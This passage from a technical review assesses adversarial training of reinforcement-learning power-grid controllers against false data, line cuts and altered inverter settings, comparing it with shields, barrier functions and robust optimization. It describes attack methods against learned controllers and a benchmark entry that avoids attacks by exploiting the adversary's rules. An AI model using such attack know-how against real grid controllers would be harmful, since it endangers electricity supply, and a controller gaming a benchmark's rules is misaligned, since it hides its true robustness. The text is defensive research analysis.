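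As printed, the attacker's formula rewards the smallest violation on any line or bus, while the defender's uses the largest. The smallest is zero unless every line or every bus is in violation. If the program follows the printed formula, the attacker is mostly maximizing cost, and there may be attacks that harm the network more.

The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that training approaches a point where small changes to the policy bring no further improvement, and that with large enough penalties the violations there stay below a chosen tolerance. The proofs need a policy that is twice differentiable, but the network uses rectified linear units, whose output has kinks. They also assume that the limits can be met with some margin, which a severe attack could make impossible, and that the constraints' gradients are linearly independent. The paper's justification for this last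 assumption covers normal operation, but the controller works after an attack. The convergence is also only local, so training could settle on a poor policy. The clean record in 500 scenarios is useful evidence, but these theorems do not guarantee that it will continue.

### Inverters with altered settings

Wang and Pal (2023), in *Destabilizing attack and robust defense for inverter-based microgrids*, deal with stability directly. Their attacker alters the droop gains of inverters in a microgrid. Near a steady operating point, small deviations x in a microgrid follow

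dx/dt = A(k) x,

where the matrix A depends on all the droop gains k. The deviations die out if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, and some pattern of deviations grows if any eigenvalue has a positive one. In the one-point example above, A is just the number −(D + k)/M, which turns positive when the attacker makes k negative enough.

Wang and Pal use TD3 to find the attack that destabilizes the system with the least effort, and then to train a corresponding defense. They tested both on a microgrid with four inverters and on a 123-bus system with ten. This is adversarial training of a controller in the full sense, and the attacker's effort is a sensible measure because a good defense should make instability harder to cause. However, a defense trained against one way of destabilizing the system could still fail against another.

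Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied attacks on inverters' voltage set-points. Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning*, use grid-forming inverters, which establish a microgrid's voltage and frequency themselves. These apply droop in the other direction, measuring power and adjusting frequency and voltage:

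f = f₀ − m(P − P_set),  V = V_set − n(Q − Q₀).

Here P and Q are the inverter's active and reactive power, f₀ and Q₀ are nominal values, and m and n are the droop gains. With the study's 1 percent frequency droop, an inverter on a 60-hertz grid lowers its frequency by 0.6 hertz as its load rises from zero to full. The attacker adds an error to V_set, and a learned controller adds a correction. The ideal correction is the error with its sign reversed, but the controller's only inputs are the resulting voltages.

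Mukherjee and colleagues split a 123-bus feeder into three microgrids, each with its own controller. Each training episode used one of seven preset attacks, drawn at random, so the controllers never faced an adversary that learned to exploit them. In 300 test scenarios, most rewards were high and a smaller number were poor. The researchers then tested the controllers in a detailed real-time simulator with 50-microsecond steps. When the attack lowered the set-points of all three grid-forming inverters at once, the system lost stability without the controllers, but voltages stayed bounded with them.

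This is better evidence on stability than the battery study provides, but it doesn't show that the task needs reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that unknown attack signals rule out rule-based controllers. But their comparison leaves out a standard integral controller, which keeps adjusting until the voltage returns to its earlier value and so can cancel a constant error without knowing its size.

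Sometimes the healthy equipment lacks the capacity to help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020), compromised solar inverters make voltages oscillate, and a learned controller changes the settings of the healthy ones to stop the oscillation. The healthy inverters had ample spare reactive power in a morning test, but at midday the controller first had to cut solar output to free capacity. Training cannot raise an inverter's rated capacity, so one rated at 100 kilovolt-amperes has none left for reactive power while it delivers 100 kilowatts, but at 80 kilowatts it can supply 60 kilovolt-amperes reactive.

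Attacks can also disrupt learned controllers. Taher and Sarwat found that altered voltage commands, like falsified measurements, disrupted coordination among the learned controllers for six inverters.

### Frequency control with false data

Droop control stops a frequency deviation from growing but usually leaves a small one behind. A slower system, automatic generation control, removes it by adjusting the output of generators in each area of the grid. It relies on the area control error,

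ACE = ΔP_tie + βΔf,

where ΔP_tie is the unplanned power flowing out of the area, Δf is the frequency deviation and β is a weight. A conventional controller changes generation until this error reaches zero.

A false frequency reading can easily mislead this kind of control. Suppose two identical areas are in balance, and the frequency sensor in one starts to read too high by e. Both controllers act until their own errors are zero. Power leaving one area enters the other, so the two ΔP_tie terms cancel when the errors are added, which leaves β(2Δf + e) = 0. The true frequency therefore settles e/2 below nominal, even though both controllers' errors are zero. If the sensor reads 1 percent too high on a 50-hertz grid, the frequency settles a quarter of a hertz too low.

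In *DRL2FC*, Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou (2024) trained a Q-learning controller in a simulation that included such attacks and compared it with three conventional designs on a two-area system. One test combined a change in demand with a 1 percent false frequency reading, another falsified the readings of power flow between the areas, and the last added a growing error to a control signal. When only demand changed, the learned controller performed about as well as the others, but under attack it was the only one that returned the frequency to nominal. It may have benefited from seeing both areas' readings. Connected areas settle at the same frequency, so a lasting difference between their frequency readings suggests that one is wrong.

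Adversarial training may not be responsible for that advantage. Shereen, Kazari and Dán found in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control* that learned microgrid controllers withstood false data better than model-based ones, even though the learned controllers had no adversarial training. Separating the effect of adversarial training from that of learning itself would require a second copy of the Q-learning controller, trained only on changes in demand.

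In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) compare a controller before and after adversarial training. They trained one controller for each of three areas on a 39-bus grid, first for 1,000 episodes with true readings and then for 100 with false ones. Each false reading is produced by a single gradient step, as in FGSM, in the direction that most reduces the controller's estimated value.

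Before retraining, random errors in one area's readings seriously disturbed the controllers, and the effect lasted several seconds after the errors stopped. The retrained controllers kept frequency deviations small even with random errors in all three areas at once, and they behaved much like the originals when the readings were accurate. The paper shows these results in plots, without summary numbers. It does not test the retrained controllers against the gradient-based errors used in training, which should be more harmful than random errors of the same size.

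The published training procedure also has a problem. The controller chooses its action from the false reading, but the program stores that action with the true reading and later updates the policy for that true reading. The attacks therefore change which actions the controller tries, but they don't directly train it to respond to false readings. A similar update worsened performance in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments.

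Even a controller with accurate data can make an attack worse. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (2025) simulates attackers who switch large loads to disturb the grid's frequency. In one scenario, droop-type control alone could not prevent instability, and adding the slower frequency control made the attack succeed about 60 seconds sooner. A defense for this system needs to be tested with both controls running.

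### Finding attacks and detecting them

Many papers on learning and grid attacks do not train a controller to keep the grid running. Prasad and colleagues train only an attacker, which alters droop gains on a simplified New England grid. They first tried every constant attack, and the most damaging one had a disturbance score of 584. Three learned attackers scored 584, 590 and 1,085. The highest score came partly from numerical instability in the simulator, so some of the damage would not occur on a real grid. Training a controller against that attacker could teach it to counter a software flaw.

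*On the Use of Reinforcement Learning for Attacking and Defending Load Frequency* (Mohamed and Kundur, 2023) also uses learning to find weaknesses in frequency control. Dimitropoulos and colleagues note that the resulting data trained a detector, which can identify an attack but cannot counter it. Two detection systems from October 2026 go further in modeling an opponent. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) reshuffles sensor identities so that an attacker cannot tell which measurement is which. It kept undetected attacks below 2.6 percent against an attacker that learned from the defender's latest settings. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes small secret changes to the output of solar panels, batteries and similar equipment, then checks whether the expected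 voltage response appears. Detectors like these could signal when a controller's data is unreliable, but restoring the grid would still require something else.

In *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection*, Aslami, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to identify which inverter was under attack. They then trained an attacker to evade it, retrained the detector on that attacker, and repeated the cycle four times. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector identified correctly. With eleven possible answers, random guessing would score about 9 percent.

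| Detector | Original attack | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 4 | 13 | 11 | 23 |
| Retrained on attacker 1 | 24 | 57 | 10 | 7 | 18 |
| Retrained on attacker 2 | 19 | 39 | 69 | 2 | 13 |
| Retrained on attacker 3 | 16 | 25 | 43 | 72 | 2 |
| Retrained on attacker 4 | 14 | 19 | 25 | 27 | 83 |
| Trained on all attacks together | 75 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

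Each detector did best against the attacker from its latest training round and became much worse against earlier ones. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a neural network had learned. The attackers changed only slightly between rounds, but that was enough to defeat the detector.

The detector trained on all the attacks together had near-perfect scores on known attacks. Aslami and colleagues caution that this was in large part because the attackers varied little, so the test attacks closely resembled those in training. When they trained another attacker against all five earlier detectors, the jointly trained detector identified only 22 percent of its attacks.

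Controllers could forget in the same way, because alternating training also updates one network against the latest adversary. They might forget less than a detector, which has to identify the right inverter, because a single action, such as discharging a battery, can counter many different attacks. Mukherjee and colleagues' controllers had some protection against forgetting because all seven attacks stayed in the training mix throughout, but those attacks never adapted to the controllers. Keeping earlier adversaries in the mix while adding new ones would address both problems, but training would take longer.

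## Does the robustness hold against an adversary the controller has not met?

Researchers have rarely tested adversarially trained grid controllers against a new adversary, so it is still unclear whether their robustness holds. In other fields, new adversaries have often beaten adversarially trained programs, although some training methods have held up well.

### Four tests of a finished controller

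The easiest test keeps the adversary and changes the scenarios. In the 2020 robustness competition, the 24 test weeks had new demand and weather, but the opponent followed the rule that teams had been able to train against. Van der Sar and colleagues also used the same opponent for training and testing.

A weaker adversary makes smaller or less well-chosen attacks. Pan and colleagues tested controllers against this kind of adversary by using random cuts. The controllers trained against a learned adversary did better than those trained on random cuts. But success against strong attacks does not guarantee success against weak ones. One way to prepare for both is to adjust the attack size during training, as Schott and colleagues do.

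A third test changes the kind of disturbance, for example from lost lines to false readings. Pan and colleagues cut lines in both training and testing. Chung and Zhang falsified voltages in both, and swapping FGSM and PGD changed only how the adversary calculates the errors. Such tests are easier to find in robotics. In *UACER* (2025), simulated machines train against an adversary, then operate without it while the researchers vary mass and friction.

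The hardest test is an adaptive adversary, one designed or trained against the finished controller. *UACER* also includes this test, freezing the controller and training a dedicated adversary against it. PGD is partly adaptive because it calculates each false reading from the finished controller's own network. Broda-Milian and colleagues went further by using gradient attacks on a battery controller that had trained against a learned adversary, with the mixed results described earlier. For line cuts, Pan and colleagues trained adversaries against competition-winning controllers, but apparently tested the hardened controllers only against the adversaries used in training.

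### A controller that prevented the attacks

The 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, a competition in the L2RPN series, shows how much can depend on an adversary's rules. Its grid has 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators, and each run lasts a week. The opponent can attack 22 lines in three regions. Scheduled attacks in each region come about 32 hours apart and last about two hours. Among the lines it can attack in a region, the opponent is four times as likely to target the most heavily loaded as the least loaded.

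The opponent attacks a region only if every line on that region's list is in service. If a line is out when an attack is due, the opponent cancels that attack, then cancels another at each following step until the region's schedule is empty. A region has about five attacks scheduled for the week, so one disconnected line could cause all of them to be cancelled within half an hour of the first cancellation.

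David Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe an entry that uses this rule in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. Their controller has no learned decision rule. When lines are heavily loaded, it collects possible actions from a stored library of substation layouts, from quick estimates of how power would shift, and from optimizers that adjust generators, batteries and renewable output. It simulates these actions ten minutes ahead and combines the best ones if that lowers the predicted cost further. It also keeps one attackable line disconnected in each of the three regions unless the grid is too heavily loaded. The researchers chose these lines in advance by simulating disconnections to find the ones that would strain the grid least.

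The controller completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in the final test and scored 64.39. To measure each component's contribution, the researchers switched off one component at a time and reran the same 764 local scenarios with the same attack schedules.

| Controller | Attacks carried out | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 62 | 706 |
| Without disconnecting the three lines | 2,378 | 679 |
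| Do nothing | 1,226 | 152 |
| Reconnect lines only | 3,513 | 92 |

Disconnecting the lines prevented about 97 percent of the attacks. The full controller completed 60 runs that the version without this step failed, but failed 33 that the other version completed. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). Some of the 33 failures may have happened because disconnecting the lines left the grid with less spare capacity.

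The comparison probably understates how much the controller benefits from the rule. Unless the grid was overloaded, even the second version would not reconnect an attackable line if it was the only one out on its region's list. So a line lost in one attack could stay out and prevent further attacks in that region. The second version faced an average of 3.1 attacks per run (about one per region), although the schedule provides for about five.

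The rule also explains why doing nothing beat reconnecting lines. A passive controller leaves an attacked line disconnected, which blocks further attacks, while reconnecting the line makes the region a target again. The benchmark therefore rewards the wrong behavior, since an operator would normally want a lost line back in service as soon as it is safe.

### Avoiding an attack and withstanding one

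Krame Kadurha and colleagues caution that the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack. Suppose each attack causes a blackout with probability q. The controller then survives a run of n attacks with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1, it survives five attacks 59 percent of the time. A controller can raise this to 90 percent by reducing the number of attacks to one, or by reducing q to about 0.02. Controllers that improved in either way would earn similar scores, but only the one that reduced q would be better prepared for an adversary with different rules.

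A controller that avoids attacks may even be worse prepared. Suppose the city with three 80-megawatt import lines imports 150 megawatts while the controller keeps one line disconnected, so the other two carry 75 megawatts each. If an attacker ignores the benchmark's rule and cuts one of them, the last line would have to carry all 150, and the city would lose power. With all three lines in service, the same cut would leave the other two carrying 75 each.

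The AI4RealNet controller can withstand some attacks. Without the three disconnections, it still completed 89 percent of its runs, with about three attacks in each. Removing one of its optimizers did more damage, lowering the number of completed runs from 706 to 631. But all these results come from one grid and one attack protocol.

The researchers also tried machine learning in earlier versions of the controller, with little success. A learned component that proposed extra actions improved the score by too little for the evaluation to detect. A learned ranking of actions only matched the hand-written one, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. Other models predicted which actions would let the grid survive an outage 40 to 200 steps ahead. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, they picked the right one 57 to 61 percent of the time,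 compared with 50 percent for guessing. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say this finding applies only to the models and data they tried.

### What a controller can learn about its adversary

People wrote the line-disconnecting rule by hand, but reinforcement learning could find a similar one, because disconnecting a line is an ordinary action and the reward rises when blackouts become rarer, whatever the reason. Training against a fixed adversary optimizes the controller's response to that adversary, including by exploiting any gaps in its rules, which is a form of overfitting.

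A controller can also exploit an adversary's timing or choice of targets. The 2020 opponent attacked once in every 24-hour period, so a controller that had just recovered from an attack could have moved to a layout that was cheaper to run but less secure until the next period began. The AI4RealNet controller sometimes prepares for the loss of the busiest attackable line because that is the likeliest target. This is sensible if busy lines do fail more often, but it would help less against an attacker that chose a less busy line.

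Designers can also overfit to an attack protocol when they choose a controller's features. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions of their controller on 208 validation scenarios to decide which features to keep. The final test used new scenarios, but testing under this protocol gave the team no reason to drop a feature that worked only under its rules.

### New adversaries outside power grids

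Research on games and simulated robots has often found that new adversaries defeat hardened programs. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. A trained adversary won 87 percent of the games as the blocker, and retraining the runner against it cut this to about 10 percent. New adversaries trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had before the retraining. They tripped the runner by lying on the ground, while the first had made it fall without touching it.

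Robustness can fail even against an adversary from another run of the same training method. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes agents that did well against the adversary from their own training run but very badly against adversaries from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries at once did much better against adversaries they had not trained with.

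Repeated rounds of training have not solved the problem either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people. An earlier adversary had exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge certain ring-shaped groups of stones. The researchers trained KataGo and its adversary in turn for nine rounds, after which KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defended KataGo, and it won 81 percent of games with another version of the ring attack.

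More search protected KataGo against that adversary, which won only 4 percent of games when KataGo searched eight times as many positions before each move. But the adversary from the ninth round still won 42 percent against a much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limits how many attacks a program can be trained against.

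The most recent large test concerns false readings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, attacked each kind of hardened controller with 2,328 newly trained adversaries. They repeated the test in a companion study of policies trained with a sensitivity penalty. The table gives scores first without attacks and then under the most damaging adversary.

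| Training | Running robot | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating with an adversary that chooses readings | 5,401 / 343 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Alternating with an adversary that chooses harmful actions | 4,294 / 1,934 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Sensitivity penalty, fixed strength | 4,903 / 3,796 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Worst-case estimates from ordinary episodes | 4,781 / 4,111 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| Sensitivity penalty, self-adjusting strength | 4,983 / 4,802 | 5,763 / 3,866 |

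Controllers that took turns training with an adversary lost most of their performance in three of the four cases, and more than half in the other. The last three methods try to limit the harm from any allowed false reading, without training against a particular adversary. That removes one way to overfit but does not guarantee robustness, because the fixed penalty failed badly on the walker, where results also varied widely. On a one-legged hopping robot, no method in either study scored above 1,600 under attack.

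Neither table of results includes an undefended controller, so these figures show how much each method lost but not how much it gained. They also show that testing against a small set of adversaries can be misleading. When Andam and colleagues compared the most harmful 5 percent of settings for one type of adversary across six defenses, the lists overlapped little. An evaluator who reuses the settings that broke one controller may therefore wrongly conclude that another is robust.

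### An attacker that adapted to a smart-grid defense

ROAM, which reshuffles sensor identities, is not a grid controller, but its designers, Haider and colleagues, tested it against an adversary that adapts. They trained an attacker against the frozen defense, retrained the defense against that attacker, and then retrained the attacker. The attacker could see how many sensors the defense had just reshuffled and how it would recover their identities.

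The next table covers the Q-learning version of ROAM. Each cell gives the result with preset attacks, then with the adaptive attacker. The error is the relative error in the recovered measurements at the attacked sensors.

| Test grid | Undetected attacks (%) | Measurement error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2 / 2.6 | 15 / 38 |
| 57 buses | 2.9 / 1.8 | 32 / 58 |
| 118 buses | 1.7 / 1.1 | 5 / 21 |

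The defense held up when measured by the share of attacks that went undetected, and it improved on two grids. But the measurement error rose on all three. Haider and colleagues put the largest increase at 2.6 times, although their figures show about four times on the 118-bus grid. The attacker's reward gave more weight to this error than to escaping detection, which may explain why the error rose while detection held up. A controller that relied on these measurements could make poor decisions even though the defense detected nearly all the attacks.

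A second version of ROAM, trained with PPO, had smaller increases in error, at most 1.9 times. However, the final attacker had trained against the Q-learning version, so the PPO version did not face an adversary made for it. The attacker's first round of training also lasted only 10,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for the original Q-learning defense.

### Dangerous lines belong to the grid

Robustness should transfer better on power grids, at least for line cuts, because the danger of an outage depends largely on where the lines run, how much they can carry and where people use electricity. Different adversaries should therefore find many of the same weak points, and a remedy for losing a line should work whatever disconnected it. Pan and colleagues found that adversaries trained against one controller also harmed others, which supports this reasoning.

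The AI4RealNet controller uses knowledge of this kind. It has a prepared substation layout for each of two attackable lines whose loss is especially dangerous. For one line with scheduled outages, it also stores 246 layouts that kept the grid running through such an outage in earlier simulations. It completed 706 runs with its preparation for scheduled outages and 689 without it. The stored layouts should be just as useful if a storm takes out the same line, as long as the controller has time to prepare.

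A grid adversary also has fewer choices than a Go player. The 2020 opponent could cut one of ten lines at any of 288 steps in a day, giving 2,880 possible attacks. A computer could simulate each of them from a given starting point. Over a week, though, there are about 10²⁴ sequences of attacks, and an early cut can change which later cuts are dangerous.

The controller's actions also change which lines matter. In the earlier example, switching from posture A to posture B moves the weak point from line 1 to line 2. Training that protects one weak point can therefore create another. The argument is even weaker for false readings, because the most harmful errors depend on the controller's neural network as well as on the grid.

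Research on self-driving cars gives some evidence that robustness partly carries over to an adversary not met in training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares simulated cars trained and tested with different kinds of dangerous traffic. Against one adversary, cars trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 37 percent of scenarios. Cars trained against the full version of that adversary crashed in 29 percent, and cars trained with either of two other methods for creating dangerous traffic crashed in 33 percent. Training against a different adversary therefore gave about half the reduction in crashes. The figures are averages over six learning algorithms, with five training runs of each.

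### A test that could settle the question

A convincing experiment would train one controller design without an adversary, with random cuts, with one learned adversary and with several. Each version needs the same number of simulated steps, the same effort in choosing settings, and several training runs. The experiment should also report computing time, because methods given the same number of steps can take different amounts of time. Andam and colleagues gave every method two million steps, but ordinary training took about 1.2 hours and one adversarial method took 4.6.

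The researchers would then freeze the controllers and test them in stages:

1. Run new scenarios with the training adversary, then with weaker ones.
2. Swap adversaries between training runs, which needs no further training.
3. Change the kind of disturbance, for example to false readings or a sudden loss of generation.
4. Train new adversaries against each finished controller, with many different settings and more than one goal, and continue until more training no longer makes them stronger.

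The adversaries should have no rule that lets a controller cancel their attacks. The researchers could also impose the same outages at the same times on every controller and count how often each one recovers. This would distinguish controllers that withstand attacks from those that avoid them. A strong search-based controller should face the same outages, because if it also fails every time, the attack may be impossible to survive.

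Results should include the worst case and the average over, say, the most harmful 5 percent of adversaries. Andam and colleagues found that ranking controllers by their mean or median score favored one that failed catastrophically against some adversaries.

A test also needs enough scenarios to distinguish a real effect from chance. In the AI4RealNet study, disconnecting the three lines changed the outcome in 93 of 764 runs, which split 60 to 33. With 208 scenarios, the same pattern would give a split of about 16 to 9, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.23). Smaller tests can mislead badly. In one ten-scenario trial, disconnecting a different set of lines scored 16.5 points higher than the original choice, but over the 208 validation scenarios the gain was only 0.8 points, which was within the noise.

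The computation looks manageable. In the companion study, Andam and colleagues needed about 1,382 processor-hours to attack one method on one robot. At the simulation speed given earlier for the 36-substation grid, an adversary that trains for a million steps needs about 27 minutes of simulation. Training 2,328 adversaries would take roughly 1,050 hours of simulation, plus time for the neural networks and any search the controller does. Researchers could divide this work among many processors.

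If the adversarially trained controllers outperformed the others only against the adversary from training, they would mostly have learned how that adversary behaves. Keeping their lead against new adversaries would mean they had learned something useful about the grid.

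## Are run-time checks or optimization better protection?

The alternatives to adversarial training restrict what the controller can do or calculate its actions from an explicit model of the grid, and some come with proofs. For line outages, there is stronger evidence for simulating actions before choosing one than for adversarial training, based on the results of the greedy and rollout controllers described earlier. The alternatives are weaker against false measurements because most of them rely on the same readings as the controller.

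| Method | What it can guarantee | What it needs to know | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing for a neural network | A simulator and a set of allowed disturbances | One pass through the network |
| Shield | The simulated next state is within limits, if some available action achieves this | The current state and a grid model | One simulation per action, or thousands if it also checks outages |
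| Security-constrained optimization | Limits hold in the model after every listed outage, if the solution is exact | A grid model, expected demand and a list of outages | Up to many minutes on a large grid |
| Stability condition | Deviations die out in the model | How the grid responds to control | One pass through the network |
| Certified bounds | The output stays in a proven range for every allowed input | The trained network and the range of inputs | None, if the proof is done beforehand |

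### A shield checks one switching action

A shield simulates each action before the controller carries it out and blocks any that would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses a simple version that looks one step ahead. If the simulation shows any line loading above 0.98, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing.

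Suppose the city with three 80-megawatt import lines is importing 150 megawatts, and the controller proposes disconnecting line 3. In the simulation, the other two lines carry 75 megawatts each, a loading of 0.94, so the shield allows the action. If the city were importing 160 megawatts, the loading would reach 1.00, so the shield would block the action and all three lines would stay in service at a loading of 0.67.

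Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Suppose the city imports 180 megawatts and line 1 has just failed, which leaves the other two lines at a loading of 1.13. The controller proposes raising generation in the city by 16 megawatts, which would lower the loading to about 1.03 and leave time to add the last few megawatts in the next step. But 1.03 is above the threshold, so the shield blocks the action and leaves the lines at 1.13. A better rule would compare each action with doing nothing and keep whichever gives the lower loading. The passive controllers in earlier tests showed that inaction often fails even without a shield.

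False measurements make the simulation inaccurate too. If the city is really importing 170 megawatts but the readings show 150, the shield still predicts a loading of 0.94 and allows the controller to disconnect line 3. The remaining lines then carry 85 megawatts each and overload.

### What shields have achieved in tests

Malik tested the shield on a 14-substation grid by forcing a line outage in each of 20 runs. A full run lasted 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

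| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, but the average peak loading was still well above the shield's threshold. An outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and there may then be no action that passes the check.

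In the hierarchical version, a high-level policy proposes changes to the grid's topology and a lower layer checks them. The shield blocked only about one action in every four runs, so the policy probably accounts for most of the further improvement. Malik did not report this test for the hierarchical policy without a shield, or for a controller that does nothing. The second comparison would be useful because the paper's appendix lists only two kinds of action, disconnecting a single line and doing nothing, and a policy that had learned mostly to do nothing might have performed just as well.

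On a 118-bus grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a shield. Average peak loading was 0.88 for that policy and 0.87 for the full system, so the test was too easy to show whether the shield prevents blackouts. It also probably used only five runs per version, which is Malik's default. None of the controllers had trained against an adversary.

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes a larger test with a more demanding check. A neural network ranks 2,030 switching actions, having learned from simulations which ones relieve overloads. The controller then simulates the top ten, with the grid intact and after the loss of single lines, and picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If all ten would leave an overload after some outage, it picks the one that works best on the intact grid.

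Over 52 week-long scenarios, each repeated with 20 random seeds, the check raised the average score from 43.84 to 44.43 and median survival from 1,293 to 1,299 steps, but the median score fell slightly. With standard deviations above 3 points, these differences could easily be due to chance. The check leaves out one line whose loss always starts a cascade within three steps, because no action on the list could pass if that line were included. On a grid with 186 lines, checking ten actions this way takes nearly 1,900 simulations per decision.

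Designers can do some of the checking in advance. De Mol and colleagues tested a set of actions that leaves each busbar with either no lines or at least two, so that losing one line cannot cut a busbar off from the grid. This adds no computation at run time, but the remaining lines may still overload.

### Control barrier functions

A one-step check may let a controller move so close to a limit that it has no safe action left. Control barrier functions reduce this risk by restricting how fast the safety margin can shrink. If h is the margin, positive when the grid is within its limits, a common form of the rule is

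h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state),

where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a voltage is at 1.03, the limit is 1.05 and γ is 0.25. The margin of 0.02 may shrink to 0.015, so the voltage may rise to 1.035. If the controller's command would raise it to 1.045, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the voltage at or below 1.035. A grid that starts within its limits then stays there, provided the filter can always satisfy the rule.

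In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) develop such a filter for frequency and voltage. At each step, it solves a small optimization problem to find the smallest change that makes the command safe. Their method includes the network's power-flow equations. They say earlier barrier methods for grids either learned the safety condition from data or used simplified models that omitted these equations and therefore the voltages. The new method also calculates in advance an outer boundary around every state the filtered system could reach. They report certified safety on a two-area test system and a 39-bus grid, for a bounded range of forecast errors.

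The proof needs an accurate model of how generators and their controls behave over time. It also covers only smooth operation between switching events, not the moment when a line fails or a controller switches one.

An attack on the sensors can also undermine this kind of filter. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) warns that an attack might deactivate a filter without triggering an anomaly detector. One remedy, used in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), is to require an action that is safe for every state the system might actually be in. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends this approach to robots with noisy sensors.

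The remedy works only if the trustworthy readings narrow down the possibilities. On the feeder whose one capacitor raises the voltage by 0.04, suppose the true voltage could be either 0.93 or 1.03. Neither choice is safe in both cases, because switching the capacitor on gives 0.97 or 1.07, and leaving it off gives 0.93 or 1.03.

### Optimizing for outages in advance

Security-constrained optimization looks for the cheapest generator schedule that keeps the grid within its limits now and after each outage on a list. For the city, it would cap imports at 160 megawatts. An exact solution is guaranteed to meet the N-1 criterion in the model, but preparing for several simultaneous outages is much harder.

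*Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) uses adversarial training methods to solve this harder problem. Its adversary can apply a fraction of each outage, with the fractions totaling at most three, much like the generator attacks in the battery study. Projected gradient descent finds a damaging combination, the program adjusts the generator schedule, and the two steps repeat. The result is a schedule rather than a neural network.

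A grid with 4,622 nodes had more than 38 billion possible combinations of three outages. The method took 21 minutes on a laptop to produce a schedule with a quarter to a third as many limit violations as ordinary optimization. It has no provable guarantee, because gradient descent may miss the worst combination. It would also be too slow to rerun every five minutes on that laptop, but it could help prepare a schedule hours ahead.

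Optimization can also fail to find any acceptable schedule. *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) looks for the smallest change in demand that leaves a simplified version of the problem with no solution. The operator would then have to relax a limit or disconnect customers.

False measurements make an optimizer solve the wrong problem. Robust optimization allows for this by planning for the worst value within a chosen range. If the import reading could be wrong by 10 megawatts, the city would have to keep the reading at or below 150 megawatts instead of 160. It would then pay for 10 megawatts of extra local generation even when the reading was correct, and an error of 20 megawatts could still let actual imports exceed 160.

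### Controllers that are stable by design

Checks every five minutes are too slow to stop oscillations that grow within seconds. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) shows that learning without a stability condition can produce unstable controllers. To avoid this, it uses a neural network whose response always increases with the frequency deviation and is zero when there is none. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) uses a similar rule for voltage and limits how steep the response can be.

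Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, extend the idea to inverters that share information. At each step, an inverter moves its reactive power q part of the way toward a target φ(v), which a neural network calculates from the voltages:

q ← q + ε(φ(v) − q).

The system is stable if the targets, taken together, fall or stay level as voltages rise, and if ε is below both 1 and 2/(1 + L²X²). Here L is the steepness of φ, and X measures how strongly reactive power affects voltage.

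Suppose there is one inverter whose target falls in a straight line as voltage rises, and LX = 3. The condition then requires ε to be below 0.2. Each step multiplies a deviation by 1 − ε(1 + LX). With ε = 0.1, the deviation shrinks by 40 percent per step, while with ε = 0.6 it changes sign and grows by 40 percent. The condition is stricter than necessary here, since any ε below 0.5 would be stable.

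The full guarantee holds for a linear approximation of the grid. For the nonlinear equations, it holds only if the grid starts close enough to its settled state. Yuan and colleagues also prove that measurement errors have a limited effect, which grows with the size of the error. They do not guarantee that voltages stay within limits, because the inverters may not have enough reactive power.

A stable controller can therefore still settle at an unsafe voltage. In the example, suppose the true voltage would be 1.00 without any control, but the meter reads 0.1 too high, the largest error that Chung and Zhang allow. The inverter lowers the voltage until it settles at 0.925, below the limit of 0.95. With adversarial training, a controller could in principle learn to discount that reading if other measurements contradict it.

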